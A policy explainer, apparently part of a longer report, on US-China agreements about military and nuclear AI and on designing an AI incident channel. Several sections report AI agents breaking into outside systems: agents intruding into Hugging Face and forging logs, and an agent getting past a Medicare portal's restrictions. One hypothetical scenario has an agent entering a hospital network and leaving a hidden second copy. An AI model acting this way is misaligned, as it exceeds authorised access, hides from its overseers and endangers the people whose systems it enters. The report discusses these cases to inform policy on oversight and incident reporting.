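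Chris McGuire, the former Biden official who has argued for agreements that would constrain Chinese AI, told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and a country in that position does not want to agree to limits. He still thought talks could help each government understand the risks.

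Kyle Chan of Brookings also considers "a grand bargain", or an arms control treaty for AI, very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He emphasises that Trump feels free to approve talks because he is confident in the US lead. If both men are right, the current US lead makes it easier to start a dialogue but harder to reach a binding agreement. A Chinese breakthrough could then make Washington less willing to talk just when China had more to offer.

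A third group thinks the governments should exchange technical information without bargaining. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the "low-hanging fruit" was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. Melanie Sisson of Brookings expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal for regular meetings of specialists also fits this view.

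McGuire's argument is convincing about treaties but much less so about the gaps Wu describes. Rivalry may prevent the two governments from limiting their models, but it does not stop them from naming an office to take calls. By September they also had a serious example to work from in the rogue agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. They could have agreed to require a call if a similar incident crossed their borders. Lack of time is a better excuse than rivalry, since the negotiators had one crowded round of trade talks to prepare the text.

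The advocates of technical exchange have the most realistic programme, and they have set a test that outsiders can apply. Experts cited by VOA said the November talks could show serious intent by starting to exchange information about recent incidents, safety practices and how each side sees the risks. Two weeks after Shenzhen, there was no public sign that specialists from the two countries had met for such an exchange.

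## What have they agreed about nuclear weapons and military AI?

American and Chinese presidents have reached two understandings about AI and weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. The second understanding is much broader, but neither government has put it in writing.

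### The Lima sentence

In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the presidents affirm "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The full Chinese account in English, *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024) from China's Ministry of Commerce, has the same wording, except that the presidents "stressed" the need. Neither sentence mentions AI, but the surrounding paragraph in each account is about it. A two-paragraph version on the Chinese government's website, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), makes the reference to AI explicit by adding "instead of AI" after "human control".

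The Chinese original, which Han and Yang reported for Xinhua, is slightly ambiguous. It can mean that humans should keep control of the decision, as in the English, or that the two countries should keep to a decision that humans control these weapons. The second reading would imply that both countries had already made that decision.

The two readouts differ on military AI outside nuclear weapons. According to the White House, the presidents also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner", but this is missing from the Chinese readout. The omission is odd, because Chinese officials use almost the same phrase, for example in a Defence Ministry statement that Geopolitechs translated in *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI*. Still, the nuclear sentence is the only one about military AI that counts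 as agreed by both sides.

The length of the negotiation suggests that Beijing was reluctant to agree to the nuclear line. The line's position in the Chinese text is weak evidence of this. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggests that Beijing showed its reluctance by leaving the line to the last sentence of the main text, but everything the presidents said together about AI comes at the end of that text.

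### Why one sentence took more than a year

Jake Sullivan said the negotiation took more than a year, so it must have started before the Woodside summit of November 2023 and at least six months before the Geneva meeting. In Lima he told reporters, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," according to the White House transcript. The Americans had probably hoped to announce it at that summit.

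The Geneva talks were not believed to have touched on decisions about nuclear use, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. If so, officials must have negotiated most of the wording elsewhere, perhaps in Sullivan's meetings with Wang Yi.

One obstacle was China's general suspicion of American proposals to reduce risk. It had a particular reason to be suspicious of a nuclear proposal, because it has long resisted talks that might limit its smaller arsenal. Asia Financial cites a Pentagon estimate of 500 operational Chinese warheads, compared with 1,770 that the United States had deployed, and a forecast of more than 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030. During such a build-up, China might worry that agreeing to even a harmless sentence would lead to negotiations about the size of its arsenal. In Lima, Sullivan distinguished arms control, which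 concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, from risk reduction, which is about avoiding mistakes and miscalculation.

The other obstacle was that agreeing to the sentence would separate China from Russia, which had opposed similar language. Sullivan doesn't explain why Russia objected. His account of China's motives is plausible, but it comes from one American, and no Chinese official has confirmed that this obstacle caused the delay.

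Xi eventually accepted the difference with Moscow, and it seems to have done little harm. A year later, Chinese and Russian diplomats met in Moscow to discuss military AI, according to TASS's *Russia, China hold consultations on military applications of AI*.

The three powers could have removed the difference on 19 November 2026, when Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. They reaffirmed that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, without a timetable. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) mentions nothing in the declaration about AI or human control. Either Russia still objects or nobody tried to include the Lima sentence.

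### From a warning to an order

The Lima sentence covers "the decision to use" nuclear weapons, which is one step in a longer process. That process could begin when a satellite detects a burst of heat over the ocean that might be a missile launch.

The first step is to work out whether the signal is real. Satellites and radars produce far more data than people can watch, so software already filters it. An AI system could select which signals reach a human. If it mistakes sunlight on clouds for a rocket, or dismisses a real rocket as sunlight, the error occurs before anyone has made a decision.

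Analysts then interpret the signal by comparing it with other intelligence, such as whether enemy submarines have left port. An AI system could combine these reports and estimate, for instance, a 90 per cent chance that an attack has begun. The officers who receive that estimate may have no time to find out how the system reached it.

Next, military advisers give the leader a set of options. AI could choose the targets, predict how the enemy would respond and rank the options. It could also leave out an option without anyone noticing, which would narrow the leader's choice.

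The leader then decides whether to launch, and the Lima sentence applies to this decision. After that, officers transmit the order and crews carry it out. AI could help route the message or adjust the missiles' aim in these later steps, and the sentence probably would not apply because a human has already decided.

So both countries could keep their word while machines did nearly all the work that leads to a launch. A president with a few minutes to decide and one recommended option on a screen is only formally in control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must be left to humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He was talking about military AI in general, but the pressure would be greatest in a nuclear crisis.

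American policy was already broader than the Lima sentence. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. The words "informing" and "executing", which the Lima sentence lacks, extend the commitment to the warning and analysis before a decision and the launch after it.

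In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) explains why AI is hard to give up in the earlier steps. It promises large military advantages in intelligence analysis, decision support, targeting recommendations and command and control, but a mistake in any of these could push a leader towards a launch. She notes that China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts.

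The Elders, a group of former world leaders, published a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons that calls on nuclear-armed states to extend decision time, stop cyber operations against nuclear command systems, and move away from "launch-on-warning", the practice of firing before the enemy's missiles have landed. These measures are among the most useful protections, though they have little to do with software. More decision time would let leaders have people check an AI system's output before acting on it.

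China should find it easier than most nuclear powers to wait before acting on a warning of attack, because it officially promises never to use nuclear weapons first and to keep only a minimal deterrent. But the Pentagon expected China to keep much of its nuclear force at higher readiness by 2030, which could leave its leaders less time to check a warning.

### What Bessent described after Shenzhen

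Bessent announced the second understanding on 20 November 2026, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, in an interview with CNBC. He gave three versions of it, which AsiaOne quotes:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", meaning AI;
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

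The three versions would forbid different things. Some warships carry guns that can fire at an incoming missile without a sailor's approval. The first version seems to forbid these guns, since firing is a military decision. The second permits them if shooting down one missile is not a "major" action. The third applies only to the start of an operation, so a commander could approve an attack in the morning and let drones choose targets for the rest of the day.

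"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word Biden and Xi used in Lima, because it covers a person who watches a screen and could in theory press a stop button. Bessent did not define "major" either.

No written statement fills these gaps. *The Epoch Times* asked the White House for more detail but had received no response when it published (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). After the trip, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes" but said nothing specific about weapons.

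Beijing has not publicly confirmed Bessent's account either. The closest Chinese statement is Xi's call in Shenzhen to keep AI under human control, but Global Times's summary of it does not mention military decisions. The Chinese readout of the September summit, as Lonergan quotes it, had already included the line "AI must be kept under human control".

But Bessent probably did not invent the agreement, because China had been saying much the same in public. Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026) reports that on 11 March 2026 Jiang Bin, a spokesperson for China's Defence Ministry, said humans must come first in military uses of AI and must control all relevant weapon systems. He was answering a question about reports that the US Department of War (the Pentagon) had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. He also objected to "giving algorithms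 the power to determine life and death", according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*.

Xi could therefore agree with Trump on this point without changing Chinese policy. It is less clear whether he thought he was making a commitment to the United States or only repeating a principle his government had used to criticise it.

### Which declarations each country has signed

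Both countries have also taken part in wider negotiations on military AI. The main forum is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. The texts governments endorse there are not legally binding. The United States has also promoted its own declaration.

| Text | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states | Endorsed | Endorsed |
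| US-led Political Declaration, November 2023 | 45 states | Led | Did not endorse |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 states at the summit, 45 later | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

China was a signatory at the 2023 summit in The Hague, according to Courthouse News and a Reuters story written at the time, *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counts 57 signatory states, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. A 2026 Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, reports that China stayed out of both earlier summits, which is wrong about The Hague.

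The Hague text is the closest thing to a written version of the Shenzhen understanding. Its signatories, including the US and China, agreed to ensure that "humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when they use AI for military purposes. They did so more than three years before Bessent announced a similar principle.

They agreed less often after that. China did not join the American declaration, which the South China Morning Post describes as a list of ten measures. Lee's *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* reports that China also declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint in September 2024. A reporter suggested to Sullivan in Lima that the Seoul text ruled out the use of AI in nuclear launches. If so, Xi agreed with Biden in November to a limit his diplomats had turned down two months earlier. He may have found it easier to accept as a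 single sentence than as part of a long document on military AI.

By February 2026 the Americans had stopped signing too. The A Coruña declaration has 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and some sharing of information about national oversight. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate. The list of states in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45 and includes the nuclear powers Britain, France and Pakistan.

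China declined to join the declaration, although Li Chijiang, the arms-control official who led its delegation, told the summit that weapon systems must always remain under human control and that China would not engage in an AI arms race. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates his remarks and summarises an article by Jin Liang of *Beijing Daily* on why both countries refused. Jin writes that China found the principles vague and feared they would lock in the West's lead, and that China is catching up in military AI and needs room to develop and deploy it.

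The complaint about vagueness is unconvincing because China had already signed a vaguer text in The Hague. The need for flexibility is a more convincing explanation, since China signed the most general text but not the more detailed ones that followed. Its preference for the UN also matters. Li asked for rules based on broad consensus under the UN, and Chinese diplomats had also recommended working through the UN when they were in The Hague.

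Jin says the United States refused because it wants to protect its lead and dislikes writing rules with China. He is a hostile source, but his explanation is consistent with Trump officials' earlier public rejection of global AI governance.

### Could anyone check?

Neither understanding provides for verification. Sullivan's point about arms control, that inspectors can count nuclear missiles but not algorithms, applies especially to a promise about human control. An inspector in a command post could confirm that an officer has to turn a key, but not whether the officer would ever refuse when the computer reports an attack. The military could also change the software the day after the inspection.

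Governments would probably not allow such an inspection anyway, because an outsider who learned enough about a nuclear command system to confirm human control might also learn how to disrupt it. Jin similarly writes that the secrecy of military AI systems makes any rule extremely difficult to verify or enforce, so each country fears that its rival will cheat.

This matters much less for the nuclear sentence than for the Shenzhen understanding. Neither Xi nor an American president has an obvious reason to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war, so each can largely rely on the other's self-interest. Sullivan said in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone doing so.

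Governments are strongly tempted to break limits on AI in conventional war. Liao says that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents do, and waiting for human approval takes time. At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a "prisoner's dilemma", because governments want responsible limits but do not want to be the only ones that observe them. Bessent told CNBC that the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition". That is doubtful, since the two militaries are competing partly over speed in battle.

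Neither understanding is known to have changed what either military does. The Biden administration had included a related prohibition in a national security memorandum a month before Lima, in addition to the 2022 review, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The nuclear sentence was at least a new public commitment for China, and Sullivan said it was the first time the two countries had made such a statement. But nothing suggests that Beijing had been planning to automate a launch.

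Since Shenzhen, neither military has announced new limits on its weapons. Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, had said on 30 September that he would set up an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, Frudd reports. Li told the A Coruña summit that China would advance "military intelligentization", its term for building AI into its armed forces. Both plans are compatible with Bessent's third version, which requires human involvement only in launching a major operation.

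Governments could make such pledges more credible without allowing inspections of command posts. They could publish which decisions they reserve for humans, or write the rule into domestic law, where rivals can read it. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced two bills in June 2026 that aim to preserve human accountability and judgment as the American military adopts AI. Congress has not passed either. A law would be more informative than a television interview and would bind the next administration unless Congress changed it, though it would not prove that soldiers obey it.

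Lonergan proposes judging the new dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, since they have no means of enforcement. By that standard, the Lima sentence is a modest success because both governments stated the same principle in the same words. The Shenzhen understanding achieves less because only one government has described what was promised, which does little to build confidence between rivals.

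### Do defence officials have an AI channel?

American and Chinese defence officials have no publicly known regular channel for discussing AI. They could raise it in existing military contacts, such as the defence policy talks and the meetings on safety at sea, but none of these exists for that purpose. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication, and CBS News describes this memorandum separately from the channel for AI incidents.

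Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng run the AI dialogue. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report, calls Bessent the lead American official on relations with China. That role explains why the Treasury secretary announced an understanding about military decisions, though he has no authority over the forces that would have to carry it out.

The obvious Chinese counterpart is the Foreign Ministry's arms-control department. Li, its deputy head, led the delegations to A Coruña and to the November 2025 consultations in Moscow. US and Chinese experts discuss military AI in unofficial meetings, but Russia is the only one of the other two large nuclear powers with which China is known to have held official consultations devoted to the subject.

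## Would an AI incident channel work in a crisis?

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to create in September 2026 is still little more than a sentence in each government's list of outcomes. Whether it could help in a crisis depends partly on details officials have yet to settle, such as who answers messages overnight, and partly on whether the two governments would use it at all when they are angry with each other.

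### What a working channel needs

Before one government can warn another, somebody at a company has to notice that an AI system has done something it shouldn't. A company that runs a model on its own computers can keep records of the model's actions, but it may not read them in time. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, in an intrusion that lasted for days. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI noticed only well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI.

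The developer of an open-weight model is even less likely to notice an incident, because it can't see what downloaded copies do. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight. A channel that relies on developers to detect incidents would therefore probably carry more American notices than Chinese ones, and Washington might come to resent that.

The company must then tell its own government. A 2025 California law gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but those reports go to the state government. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Karson and Koh call both countries' reporting systems underdeveloped. They would start work on the channel anyway, because waiting for those systems to mature could take too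 long.

Officials also need a threshold for when to tell the other country about an incident. Karson and Koh would count an event if an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave VOA an example that fits this definition, an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In the same article, Paul Triolo suggested a much lower threshold: an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

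The break-ins at Hugging Face and at an Australian health portal, the two best-known agent incidents of 2026, would meet Triolo's test. They would probably fail Karson and Koh's, since neither is known to have put lives at risk. A high threshold reserves the channel for emergencies, but it may delay a warning until the harm is done. A sensible compromise would be to send routine notices for intrusions and urgent ones for danger to life.

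The channel needs named people at each end who can understand the message. For the United States, Karson and Koh suggest the State Department, supported by the government's model testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. For China, they suggest the Foreign Ministry with the Cyberspace Administration. They prefer civilian agencies because they think political quarrels are more likely to disrupt military contacts than civilian ones. They wrote soon after the May summit. Trade negotiators now run the dialogue, so other agencies would have to lend the technical staff.

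Both sides should agree in advance on a form for the message, in both languages, so that nobody has to draft one under pressure. At a minimum, the sender would state which system is involved, who operates it, when the event began, which networks are affected, whether the system is still running, and what the recipient should do. Karson and Koh point to existing templates, including one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

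The recipient also needs proof that the message is genuine. Software that can forge logs, as the Hugging Face agents did, might also forge a reassuring message from a government. Diplomats have long guarded against forgery with dedicated lines, secret codes exchanged in person and regular test messages, and all three would work here.

Finally, the channel needs rules on what the sender may withhold. No government will want to explain how a company's model works or exactly which weakness it exploited. Karson and Koh would limit the channel to technical facts and keep out intelligence, attempts to assign blame, and arguments about AI policy. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but only if both sides protect sensitive information well.

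The published agreement contains none of these parts. Bessent has since said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, which hints at a threshold. But on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that month that the two sides had confirmed another session of the dialogue for 27 November. There is no public report that it took place.

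### A hospital intrusion, hour by hour

Suppose an American company is testing an agent on a Monday afternoon in January. While looking for medical data, the agent gets into the network of a hospital in western China. In this hypothetical timetable, every part of the channel works.

| Beijing time | Washington time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 02:00 | Monday 13:00 | The agent enters the hospital's network, and the laboratory system begins to fail |
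| 02:40 | 13:40 | The company's monitoring software flags the traffic; engineers stop the agent ten minutes later |
| 03:30 | 14:30 | The company identifies the hospital and calls the US government's duty officer |
| 04:15 | 15:15 | Officials decide that the danger to patients meets the threshold |
| 04:30 | 15:30 | The Americans send an urgent notice |
| 04:40 | 15:40 | The Chinese duty officer checks the codes, acknowledges the notice and alerts the hospital |
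| 06:30 | 17:30 | The Chinese reply that the hospital has isolated its laboratory system, but that something is still active on another machine |
| 07:15 | 18:15 | The company finds and stops a second copy of the agent, and the Americans confirm this |

The notice at 04:30 can be short. The Americans write that a company's test has gone wrong, that the agent entered at about 02:00 and that engineers stopped it at 02:50. They list the internet addresses it used, so that the hospital knows where to look, and promise more information within two hours. They leave out the model's design and the details of the weakness the agent found.

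The hospital can check much of this against its own records. If the activity from those addresses stopped at 02:50, the American account becomes more believable. If it continued, the Chinese can ask why, and the two sides find the second copy that way.

Without a channel, Chinese technicians who found software from American addresses moving through a hospital's network, perhaps hiding its tracks, couldn't easily tell whether it was a runaway test or the start of an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would currently assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

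The timetable also assumes that the company notices first. In the Hugging Face incident, others noticed before OpenAI did. The channel therefore has to carry questions as well as warnings. A Chinese official should be able to ask at 03:00 whether anyone in the United States has lost control of an agent, and an American official would then need a way to ask every large AI company within minutes.

### Why Canberra heard in September about a breach in June

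Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, it turned to a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It got past the portal's restrictions and retrieved public and non-public data. The portal held statistics, not patients' medical histories, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached personal records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) follows the case through emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

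OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching through billions of past evaluation and training runs. The Hugging Face intrusion was one reason for the search, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. The company waited another 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts".

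At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff first saw the email in a daily check the following afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. After a weekend, they confirmed the weakness on 15 September and reported it to the national cyber security centre that day. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email.

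About 92 days passed before news of the breach reached the top of the Australian government. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice and record the incident, and at least 29 to check it and write to the government. The government then took nine days to pass the message up. An official channel could have shortened only those nine days. A legal duty to report within a day or so could have removed most of the 29. Only better monitoring, which diplomats can't supply, could have shortened the first and longest delay.

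Australian government systems also failed to detect the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late notice.

This happened between close allies, the company eventually offered its help, and nobody suggested it was an attack. A Chinese ministry that received the same email 83 days after the event would find the innocent explanation much harder to believe. Such incidents are not rare. OpenAI had disclosed six other cases of misbehaving agents the week before Albanese's announcement, and Anthropic, Google and Meta have also reported agents that entered outside systems.

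### What earlier lines did in real events

Most people picture an AI incident channel as something like the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet ambassador in Washington depended on a telegraph messenger to carry his reports to the Western Union office. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) recounts that the embassy could only pray he would not stop to chat on the way. The two governments opened a direct link the next year. It carried written text, which gave each side time to translate and think, and operators tested it constantly.

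The hotline proved useful in the Six-Day War of 1967. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war. An AI channel would be meant to prevent very similar misunderstandings. The hotline couldn't change a policy, though. In December 1979, President Jimmy Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but Leonid Brezhnev defended the invasion and the troops stayed.

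The lines between Washington and Beijing have a worse record. The governments set up a leaders' hotline in 1998 and a military one, the Defense Telephone Link, in 2008. Karson and Koh write that calls went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and after a Chinese fighter and an American reconnaissance aircraft collided near Hainan Island in 2001. When US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, Beijing left the military line unused and cancelled several related sets of talks. The following year, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart about a Chinese balloon over the United States. Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that the Chinese military did not connect the call.

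The military line is known to have worked at least once. In 2020, American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack before the US election. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly used the line to reassure his counterpart and promised to call ahead if the United States decided to attack. Ruhl warns that most crisis communication is secret, so the public record probably overrepresents failures.

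Still, each failure came during a public quarrel in which China had a grievance or had been embarrassed, and a Chinese officer who picked up the phone might have seemed to accept the American version of events. Milley, by contrast, was offering reassurance about a scare the public didn't yet know of, so Beijing risked little by answering.

The line is also slow even when both sides want to talk. Karson and Koh report that setting up a call takes 48 hours' notice. In the hospital example, the two sides would first have spoken on Thursday.

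Military contacts have recently improved. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and officers discussed unsafe encounters at sea in Shanghai later that month. But a memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing announced after the September summit, was still unfinished. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) links the slow progress to differing views within the US administration, so the reluctance is not only on the Chinese side.

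The cyber agreement of September 2015 is a different kind of precedent. Presidents Barack Obama and Xi promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. They also set up a ministerial dialogue and a hotline for requests about cybercrime. At the dialogue's first meeting that December, the two sides discussed a huge theft of personnel records from the US government. Chinese state media reported that Chinese investigators had found criminals, not the state, responsible. Beijing had reportedly arrested some suspects, but American officials could not establish whether they had committed the theft.

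The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by China-based groups had fallen sharply. It dated the start of the fall to mid-2014, before the agreement, so the agreement can explain at most part of it. By late 2018 American officials were publicly accusing Beijing of breaking its promise. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, calls the agreement "short-lived and unenforceable", because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

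An incident channel requires much less of the two governments than the 2015 agreement did, since neither has to give up a profitable activity. But the problem of intent remains, because "this was an accident" is also a claim about intent. The recipient will believe it only if the sender supplies facts that the recipient can check.

### A missile or a pathogen?

Ruhl proposes an AI agreement modeled on one from 1971, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other about nuclear accidents and to give warning of some missile launches. The AI version could also include notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. Those notices would be much harder to negotiate than accident notices, because both sides treat such plans as secrets.

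A bigger weakness of the comparison with nuclear weapons is that governments own those weapons, so the officer who first learns of an accident already works for the state that has to report it. With AI, the first person to know may be an engineer at a private company, or a hospital technician who has never heard of the company. Nuclear accidents are also rare, whereas AI companies disclosed break-ins by AI agents every few weeks in the summer of 2026.

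Yang (2026) argues in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* for a comparison with disease, which in several respects is better than the comparison with missiles. An outbreak usually starts unintentionally, crosses borders and is discovered somewhere the national government doesn't control.

Under the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, officials assess an unusual outbreak by asking whether it is serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of making that assessment. Each country keeps an office that the WHO can reach at any hour. The WHO can also ask a government about an outbreak it learned of from other sources.

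An AI version could use similar questions: whether the system is still active, whether it has entered a network that people's lives depend on, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether the victim could mistake the incident for an attack. A duty officer could answer these in a few minutes without knowing how the model works, but could not do the same with a test based on "superintelligence".

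A system like disease reporting would also have covered Australia, which a channel between the US and China would not have helped. Neither of the two best-known break-ins of 2026 had a Chinese victim. Karson and Koh still favour a bilateral channel, because two parties are easier to coordinate than many and the US and China lead in frontier AI. They would leave room for others to join later.

But governments often break the rules on reporting disease outbreaks. At the end of 2019, the WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan from a notice on a local health authority's website and had to ask Beijing for details. Prompt reporting can also hurt the country that does it. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted flights from southern Africa within days. An AI company that expects lawsuits or a ban after an honest report has the same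 reason to keep quiet.

The disease system would also be politically difficult to copy, because it depends on an international body and the United States left the WHO in January 2026. Its 24-hour deadline is too long when an AI agent can cross a network in minutes. The two governments could borrow the disease system's questions, routine reports and duty offices while keeping the hotline's fast, direct connection.

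### Is a channel worth building?

The main reason to build an AI incident channel is to prevent misattribution, in which a government mistakes an accident for an attack and retaliates. A government planning an attack would also send a message calling it an accident, but the recipient does not have to take the message on trust. To be believed, an attacker would have to hand over the addresses it was using and then stop, which would defeat most of the purpose of attacking.

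Supporters also want officials to get used to talking before an emergency. In *Before the first AI crisis*, a post for the Californian think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". Karson and Koh would keep the channel active with regular exchanges about minor matters. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University adds, in Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026), that the two sides need only recognise that they share vulnerabilities, and don't have to trust each other first.

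Regular use has not kept other channels open. American and Chinese military officers were already meeting regularly in 2022, but Beijing cancelled those meetings after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Regular contact helps officials know whom to call and what the other side means by a word, but they still need permission to answer.

Rush Doshi, who was China director at the National Security Council under Biden, sees some value in creating a hotline. But he says in Mint's *US and China pursue guardrails to stop AI rivalry* that what matters is "whether the Chinese will use the hotline, which historically they haven't done", and the record supports him on that history.

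A well-designed channel could still reduce the problem by sending written notices, which arrive even if nobody answers the phone and can help a hospital disconnect the right machines. Beijing would also have more reason to read a notice than it had to take Austin's call, because a Chinese hospital would be in danger. Doshi's doubt is most serious when the Americans need something from China, for example if a Chinese AI agent has entered an American network and only its developer can stop it.

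Washington might not be willing to use the channel either. An American official would have to tell a rival, within hours, that an American company had lost control of its product. Company lawyers would object, and members of Congress might too. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, also questions whether the two sides would use the channel effectively. Lim and Kok point out that the plan leaves out the private sector, which is a serious gap because the companies hold most of the evidence.

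Announcing a hotline may also falsely reassure leaders that they have dealt with the risk, while companies continue to test agents as carelessly as before. Harjani expects the channel to do little to slow the competition between them. Karson and Koh would answer that a channel costs little and need not replace anything else. That is a fair reply if the governments keep working on prevention.

A channel could also make silence more dangerous. Once it exists, officials in Beijing may reason that if an intrusion were an accident, the Americans would have told them. But OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the Australian breach, and for most of that time Washington probably didn't know about it and so couldn't have sent a warning. The rules should therefore state that a missing notice doesn't prove an intrusion was deliberate, and the victim should be able to ask about it before drawing conclusions.

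The last objection is that notices could leak vulnerabilities. An American warning that an agent had broken into a certain kind of hospital software would reveal to Chinese intelligence a weakness in software that American hospitals may also use. The sender can reduce this risk by naming the affected machines but not the weakness while the software's maker prepares a fix. But the Chinese hospital has those machines and can learn much about the weakness from them, with or without a notice. The channel adds more risk when the incident has not yet affected the recipient. If thieves stole a powerful American model, a prompt warning would help China prepare its defences but would also alert its intelligence services that a stolen copy existed, so American officials would probably hesitate longest over sending it.

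## What have China's AI talks with the UK and the rest of Europe produced?

Britain and China held official talks on AI in May 2025, halfway through the two years in which the US and China held none. France had signed a joint declaration on AI with China a year earlier, and the European Union covers AI in a broader digital dialogue with China. European governments have found it easier than the Americans to keep talking to China, but outsiders can check very little of what the talks have produced. China has no publicly known joint project with any European government on the safety of frontier models.

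### The invitation to Bletchley Park

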